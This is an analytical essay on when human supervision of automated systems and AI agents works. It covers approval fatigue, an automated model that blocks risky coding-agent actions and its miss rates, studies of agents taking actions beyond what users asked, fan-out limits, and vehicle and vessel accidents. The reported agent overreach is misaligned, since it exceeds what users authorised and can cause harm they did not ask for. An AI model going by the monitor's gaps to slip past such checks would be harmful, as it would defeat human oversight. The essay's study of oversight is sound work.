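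That tie is hard to interpret. No participant succeeded with both interfaces, although about nine would have done so by chance, so something other than the interface, such as the order or choice of tasks, may have decided the outcome. People clearly felt more in control with the new interface, but there is no evidence that they used that control better, which makes their higher trust a doubtful benefit. They may have understood the situation better, since their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 13 percentage points with the new interface and 26 with chat, but this rests on about 20 answers for each.

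Other studies also find that better controls or displays don't automatically make people better at catching errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in the usual step-by-step record of an agent's work, and that a redesigned display helped them find errors faster. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which summarises this research, the new display raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

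Experts can steer an agent very effectively midway through a task. *Plover* (2026) presents a system in which users revise a shared plan while the agent operates a computer. Yang and colleagues report that one of the system's designers intervened in 26 failed runs and improved 23. The designers treat this as an upper limit, because an ordinary user would not know the system as well or be told in advance that the run was going to fail.

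### The case for automated checks

If people approve nearly everything, it may be safer to ask them less often. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode by default. In this mode, the agent can freely read files and edit those inside the project. A second AI model checks riskier actions against the user's instructions and blocks those that seem dangerous or unauthorised. This model doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decisions.

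In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the check blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the check would stop about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. A person who had to approve all 10,000 and was no more alert than the paid testers would stop one or two of the dangerous ones.

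Anthropic also ran the check on the 1,053 dangerous commands it had shown those testers. The check blocked 937 and the testers blocked 143. Only six of the commands the testers refused had got past the check, so using both would have stopped 943. On these figures, asking an ordinary reviewer to approve every step adds almost nothing to the automated check.

Yan's experiment is less favourable to automation. Yan gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had a model review them, and a third set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid certain kinds of action. Yan's figures imply that the first group blocked about 60 percent of the actions that went beyond the request, the automated review about 54 percent and the group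 with rules about 40 percent.

The rules did badly mainly because people avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. But people who judged each action did at least as well as the automated review, a very different result from Anthropic's. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were improper, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of safe ones. People seem able to judge requests when there are few of them and many deserve a refusal. An automated check that passed along only doubtful cases would create those conditions.

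Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval involved serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic's figures also all concern its own product. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but points out that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

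Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and its engineers wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually examines every action. Selective review would focus people's effort on plans, irreversible actions and finished work, where they have something substantial to judge. It would also leave them with less frequent but harder decisions. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and by then the user may not have looked at the agent's work for an hour.

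## When is human supervision more than nominal?

A user who has ignored an agent for an hour is still formally its supervisor. The driver in San Antonio was also formally a supervisor while looking at a screen for four of the last five seconds before the crash. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tried to work out what such people would need to prevent harm reliably.

### Four conditions for the supervisor

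In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that supervision is meant to reduce risk. They argue that a supervisor must have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to be effective.

A supervisor has causal power if they can make a real difference to the machine or its effects. For a factory robot, this might require a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the supervisor can disregard a ranking and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button. The 737 MAX was a harder case because the pilots' trim switches did stop MCAS, its automated flight-control software, but only for five seconds. Anyone testing for causal power should therefore check that a control prevents the harm, not just that it has some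 effect.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to choose well. The supervisor needs to know what the machine is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what intervening would do, but this knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. The crew of Air France 447 could move the controls but did not recognise the stall, so they did not know which way to move them. Researchers can test this condition by stopping a task and asking the supervisor questions, as they did with the MD-11 pilots.

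Self-control means being able to choose any available course of action and carry it out. A person may lack it because they are drunk or because their job is badly designed. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which might be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The vigilance experiments suggest this worry is realistic, and an employer can't solve the problem just by telling people to concentrate.

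A supervisor with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. A recruiter who must fill a post with the best candidate and check the ranking software for unfairness may find that the two duties conflict. Supervisors who must write a report every time they overrule a machine may avoid overruling it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. She described monitoring as very boring but very responsible, with no chance to gain or keep the skills that the responsibility requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying jobs could encourage better intentions. This is plausible, but it is based on design workshops and theories of work, not on measurements of how many failures people caught.

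Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for preventing a harm if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. It follows that a supervisor kept ignorant by the system's design can't supervise effectively and doesn't deserve blame for failing to. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the job. They consider this vagueness a strength, but it lets a company claim to meet the conditions without committing to a measurable standard.

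### The time condition

A supervisor can have all four and still be too slow. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that can undermine knowledge and causal power, but it is useful to state it as a separate condition:

*t*(detect) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

The four steps follow one another, so their durations add up. Detection time and the time to harm both start when the fault occurs, and the time to act includes the machine's response time. Sterz and colleagues describe a supervisor who sees that a robot is milliseconds away from injuring a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision, which seems fair, but a person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to even a simple signal. If the robot is only milliseconds away, it will injure the worker before the supervisor can press the button, even though the supervisor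 has self-control.

The figures below are invented, but they show how the condition separates two kinds of plant:

| | Fast reactor fault | Slowly overfilling tank |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 s | 2 min |
| Understand | 10 s | 5 min |
| Decide | 3 s | 1 min |
| Act | 2 s | 4 min |
| **Total** | **16 s** | **12 min** |
| Harm occurs after | 5 s | 30 min |

A better alarm can't make a reactor operator fast enough, because the operator would need 15 seconds even if detection were instant. Bainbridge used the pressurised water reactor as her example of a process that needs a reliable automatic response. She pointed out that some failures give no warning in the preceding readings, so an operator who had been following the plant closely would be no better prepared. If a response needs more separate actions than a person can perform in time, she wanted the machine to do some of them and a highly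 practised operator to do the rest.

The operator has 18 minutes to spare, but only after noticing the fault promptly. The other steps take ten minutes, so the operator must notice the fault within 20 minutes. If there is no alarm and the operator checks the tank every 40 minutes, that will happen only half the time. An alarm would solve this problem, whereas faster valves would help only a little.

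The condition has to hold for slow responses too, because the driver takeover experiments showed that average times are not a safe basis for this calculation. The greater the possible harm, the larger the share of slow responses that must meet the condition.

### Control without a hand on the switch

Nobody can step in during a five-second reactor fault, but people can decide beforehand when the plant should shut itself down. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a theory of control that allows for this. They developed it for weapons that choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but nobody had explained in detail what that meant.

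Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being present, or "in the loop", is not enough to give a person control of a machine. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on affects the outcome without having the information or options to control it. The two adapted a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons and come from a decision-making process that is their own. They turned it into two necessary conditions for human control of machines.

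The tracking condition requires the machine to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to them, even if circumstances change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. MCAS failed in a similar way, because it responded to a sensor reading that no longer matched the angle of the wings.

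Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the machine must understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account. The name comes from the idea that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as when a driver too drunk to control a car is responsible for having decided to drink. If an operator could not have known about a defect, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

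A written procedure can name someone as responsible without ensuring that they have the knowledge the tracing condition requires. A general deploying an autonomous weapon, for example, would have to judge whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off immediately.

The two conditions require little of the person on duty. A machine can satisfy tracking by following its designers' reasons rather than its operator's, and the person who understands it may be in an office hundreds of miles away. The theory therefore suits automatic shutdown, but it can't replace Sterz and colleagues' conditions where a company relies on someone to intervene. Meeting the two conditions also doesn't guarantee a good result. A weapon is under meaningful human control even when a commander knowingly uses it for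 an unlawful attack, as long as it does what the commander wants.

Tracking is also hard to verify because a machine might meet an unlimited range of circumstances. Anyone can test the classifier with a picture of a husky in snow, but they must first suspect that snow affects how it labels the animal.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

A supervisor who could meet every condition with one machine may fail with five. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate the limit, which they called fan-out. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (*IE*) is, roughly, how long the operator needs to get it going again. Then

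fan-out = *NT*/*IE* + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. While the first robot works alone, the operator can attend to four others for 15 seconds each, then return to the first just as it needs help.

This works only if no two robots need help at once. Suppose two of the five need help at the same moment, and each will do damage unless the operator finishes dealing with it within 20 seconds. If each takes 15 seconds, the operator finishes with the second after 30 seconds, which is 10 seconds too late.

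Requests that come at random will often overlap. The table is based on the assumptions that both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages of 60 and 15 seconds, and that the operator handles one request at a time.

| Machines | Requests that find the operator busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 3 s |
| 3 | 38% | 7 s |
| 5 | 69% | 19 s |

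Even with two machines, one request in five has to wait. Whether that matters depends on what the machine does while it waits. A search robot that stops at an obstacle only loses time, but an aircraft can't stop. Fan-out was meant to measure how much work an operator can get from a team of robots, so it is a poor guide to how many machines the operator can keep safe.

The estimate of how many robots one person can manage also tends to be too high. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divided interaction into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer as robots are added, so interaction time will rise above 15 seconds. Early measurements had also overestimated neglect time, partly because people stepped in before a robot got stuck or didn't trust it with a long task. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson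 and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In that study, the two most common earlier models both overestimated how many robots people could manage.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that including the time drones spend waiting for an operator reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 percent in one simulation. The main delay was the time operators took to realise that a drone needed them. In a highly automated system where operators dealt only with exceptions, the reduction was still 36 percent, which would lower an estimate of five machines to about three.

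A low average workload can hide the same problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task, but cautions that these averages don't limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long they could wait. At the top of that range, if alerts came at random, about a quarter of them would arrive while the operator was busy with another robot.

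### Driverless cars that ask for help

Driverless taxi companies use remote staff to support many cars at once. At Waymo, the largest US operator, the car normally keeps driving itself while a remote worker helps it interpret a confusing situation. If the car stops while it waits for help, a delayed response is less dangerous, but the car can block the road.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars needed help for the same reason. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm this. Waymo said afterwards that a spike in these requests had created a backlog, and that the delays had contributed to congestion. The calculation above assumed that requests for help are independent of one another, but a power cut across a whole district causes many at once. A company that plans its staffing around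 an ordinary day will then have too few people to answer them.

DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, reports that Waymo's cars drew public scrutiny over malfunctions during a power cut and traffic jams on 4 July. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, describes proposed federal standards intended to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency services. Stopping may protect a car's passengers but delay an ambulance behind it, so "stop and ask" is not safe for everyone.

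Remote staff also can't respond to a request for help that the car doesn't send. In November 2026, US regulators were investigating whether a software fix had worked, after further reports of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The inquiry covers nearly 2,900 cars. If a car's software wrongly classifies passing a bus as allowed, a remote worker can prevent the mistake only if they are already watching that car.

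### The Lake Erie collision

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motorboat travelling at about 20 knots hit a 16-foot uncrewed research boat off Monroe, Michigan. The collision slightly injured the motorboat's operator and destroyed the research boat, which belonged to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026) reports that the research boat's remote pilot was working from home and that the boat's navigation cameras were off.

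The research boat was in a mode that returned it to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away, but it could not assess nearby traffic or move out of the way. Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, reports that it also had no means of sounding a warning. The NTSB concluded in October 2026 that the pilot's passive monitoring was insufficient and, together with poor visibility, had effectively left the boat without a proper lookout.

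The pilot was nominally supervising the research boat, but had little chance of knowing about the approaching boat with the cameras off. Turning them on would have helped only if the pilot was watching and had time to act. At 20 knots, a boat 300 metres away arrives in about 29 seconds. In that time the pilot would have had to spot it, realise it was not going to turn, and move the research boat clear without being able to sound a horn.

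The motorboat's operator was not in a good position to prevent the collision either. The research boat rose only about a foot above the water, in three-foot waves, and the motorboat's radar and chart plotter were off, which the rules allowed. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) lists the NTSB's six recommendations, most of which concern visibility and safety standards. In one, the NTSB asks NOAA to match its remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, mode and location. A boat operating in the same way may need little attention in an empty bay but constant attention on a busy route.

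### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These systems include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the supervisor to:

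- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks are sensible because pairs in the automation bias experiment missed as many events as people working alone.

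These rules cover knowledge and causal power in some detail. They do much less to ensure self-control, since being aware of automation bias doesn't keep a bored person alert. Article 14 also has no explicit test of whether a supervisor can act in time and no explicit limit on how many systems one person may watch, although a regulator could argue that oversight is not "effective" if the supervisor is always too late. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks for describing what supervisors must be able to do but paying little attention to whether they realistically can at each decision.

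The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have separate approval rules.

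### Can a supervisor make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. A supervisor then gives false reassurance, and an agency can use a flawed algorithm because someone is supposed to catch its mistakes. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed supervision works before relying on it.

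The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described how, after an accident, a human operator with limited control may take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included Air France 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station.

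The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a difficult test of both arguments. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when an Uber test car hit her. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB found that the automated system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. When the system recognised an emergency, it delayed braking by one second, which Uber had programmed it to do to prevent unnecessary hard stops. It alerted the employee about 0.2 seconds before impact.

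The employee had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the harm. So the employee had causal power and could have had the necessary knowledge by watching the road, but did not do the job. Uber had made failure more likely by reducing the crew from two people to one, doing little to check whether its drivers were paying attention, and disabling Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

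The NTSB gave the employee's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and inadequate supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber criminally, but they charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This outcome resembles Elish's crumple zone, except that the employee's own conduct was a substantial cause of the crash.

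Civil courts can divide blame more finely. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held a Tesla driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver, who was using Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle she was standing near. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict doesn't bind later courts, but it shows that a manufacturer can be held liable even when the driver is obviously at fault.

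Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat will generally not be criminally liable for how an authorised car drives itself. That person remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and becomes responsible for the driving once the time allowed for responding to a takeover request has ended.

Supervisors seem to feel more responsible when they have a real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed in a simulation. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. This fits Sterz and colleagues' account, although people's feelings after a simulated crash don't settle how much blame they deserve. It also suggests that a company that gives its supervisors no real options may end up with people who don't feel responsible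 for preventing harm.

### The replies to Green

Defenders of human supervision accept much of this criticism but do not think it justifies removing the supervisor. Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and to research on how to help them do so more often. In one promising method, the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95 percent. If the set has only one answer, the machine proceeds, and if there are several, a person chooses among them. This has made decisions more accurate on some tasks. However, nobody checks the machine when it gives only one answer, so the method is a poor defence against high-confidence errors.

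Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents need supervision while they are running because nobody can list all their possible actions and failures beforehand. This is a good reason for some check, but the checker need not always be a person. Green could also reply that needing supervision does not show that anyone can provide it.

Another defence is that society may want a person in charge for reasons besides accuracy. Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk ones without them. That may well be true, but, as Green complains, the public has been misled if it is reassured by a supervisor who can't intervene.

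Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the most useful answer because they spread the duty beyond the last person in the chain. They want someone with enough understanding and motivation to prevent harm, as well as someone to hold responsible afterwards. Operators should check, before they start, whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must make that check possible, and may bear the responsibility if they don't. For example, this check would have shown, before the Lake Erie boat left shore, that it had no horn and that with its cameras off its pilot had little chance of seeing what was coming.
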